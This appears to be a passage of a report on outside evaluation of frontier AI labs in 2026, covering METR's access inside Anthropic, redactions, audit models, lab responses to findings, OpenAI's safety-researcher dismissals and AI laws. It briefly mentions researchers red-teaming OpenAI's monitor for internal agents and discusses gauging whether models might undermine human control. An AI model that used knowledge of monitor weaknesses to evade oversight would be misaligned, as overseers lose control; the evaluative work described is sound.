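Evaluators also need time. The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and the third allows more. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is seldom long enough to design a new test or rerun one that failed. An evaluation that short can still show that a model is dangerous, but if evaluators find nothing, they can conclude little more than that the model has no obvious problems.

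### METR inside Anthropic

Some questions, such as whether a lab's research is speeding up, require access to the company as well as the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members.

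*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

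These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge the report's argument better than its facts.

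Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for its work there. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it can manage without fees from labs. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

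Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, METR needs a lab's permission to return, which puts pressure on it even if its funding is independent. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI has let METR examine particular incidents and systems. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable arrangement, and METR's list of published work includes no review devoted to that lab.

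### The dispute over automated research

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. In a review published on 8 May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR objected mainly to the staff survey on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The survey was small and offered only coarse answers, and its questions were framed in a way METR thought unhelpful. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Small surveys can't rule out much. For example, if 20 employees all said that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher, as many as one in seven of their colleagues might still think it could.

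In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It didn't trust the method Anthropic had used, which could have given the wrong answer about a stronger model.

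From 12 August to 29 October, METR looked at better evidence by reviewing Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. On 5 November, it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR wrote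 that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

The published figures are good evidence of some acceleration, but weaker evidence that the pace had doubled. METR based its central estimate partly on material that readers can't see. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

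METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, while other factors, such as hiring, may explain some of the rest. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than a doubling due to AI alone, but five days later Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated research.

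Also on 5 November, METR criticised how Anthropic had described the acceleration in August. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report, so it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

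Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate. But readers would have taken it as reassurance that the company was below an important threshold, when its own staff thought the company might already have crossed it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the difference without seeing the private report.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR described in general terms what it couldn't show, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

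For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That covers much more than the narrow categories it described in October, perhaps because the work had started two months before that announcement. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

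Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The safety argument for these redactions is that if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods that made one company faster would make the problem worse. But Anthropic would want to keep those methods from its competitors even if it saw no danger, so outsiders can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. The safety argument is also stronger for some redactions than for others. A description of a new training method could help a rival directly, while a single figure for how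 fast algorithms are improving would reveal much less.

### Published evidence or confidential audits

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argued before these redactions that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies make claims too vague to verify and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks evaluators should work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, test them and show others the results.

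Cotra expects labs to learn from each other's safety methods if the published details are good enough to copy. Rival companies have difficulty sharing such details privately, for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists could also help set standards, and they have less to gain than a lab's employees from moving fast. Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, so a lab couldn't easily get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are necessary, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

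In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that publication can be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and most people couldn't interpret them. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, who publish conclusions that others rely on. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have similar access to models, training, computing budgets, internal decisions and staff. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full one.

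The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second is the near-term goal for the leading labs, and it requires auditors to rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The proposal also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that a separate body supervise them.

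A confidential audit suits facts that an expert can simply confirm. Anthropic said that its biological filters were protecting its models, but they weren't running on its contractors' platforms. An auditor with access to every platform could have found that gap and reported it without publishing anything dangerous. Cotra has the better case on questions such as how much AI has sped up research, which have no comparable yes-or-no check. METR's own team disagreed about the evidence, so other scientists would need to see it to judge whether the majority was right.

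The two methods could also support each other. If Anthropic gave its unredacted evidence to a second evaluator or a regulator, METR's would no longer be the only outside judgement, though the public would still not see the evidence.

### Whether labs act on what outsiders find

An evaluator can find a serious problem without the lab fixing it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to evaluators' findings. The study collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

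Many findings did not describe a danger. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might matter under labs' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

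Companies did not necessarily ignore the 154 findings, which make up 86% of the 179 significant ones. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to similar ones, or make one broad improvement that addresses dozens of findings without naming any. It may already have retired the model, or reasonably think the evaluator was wrong. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

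The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators reported only to the company. Labs may act on these more often, because evaluators report many of them before release, when a model is easier to change and the lab has asked for advice.

The study shows that outsiders usually can't confirm that a company acted. Even a documented response may need checking. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the software OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the systems it was using, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

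Governments did little to force a response. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those involved binding action. Evaluators generally lack the powers that regulators of food, drugs and aviation normally have to require a response, set a deadline and return to inspect the repair.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

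OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what information they had shared or which rule they had broken.

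The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

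They sent the letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In it they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an evaluator. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, it hasn't explained the details, so other employees have to guess how much they may tell METR. Some will probably say less than the rules allow. A company that wants its staff to answer an evaluator candidly could publish those rules and let the evaluator say whether staff had become more guarded.

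### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

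Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require specific tests, define what result should stop a release, or require an outsider to check the findings.

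New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The European Union goes further on outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including details that the public version leaves out.

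The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as at least their limited level of access, including versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 working days, or four weeks, as enough time for most evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks after its previous model, so evaluators who had the full four weeks for each would have to start on the second before finishing the first.
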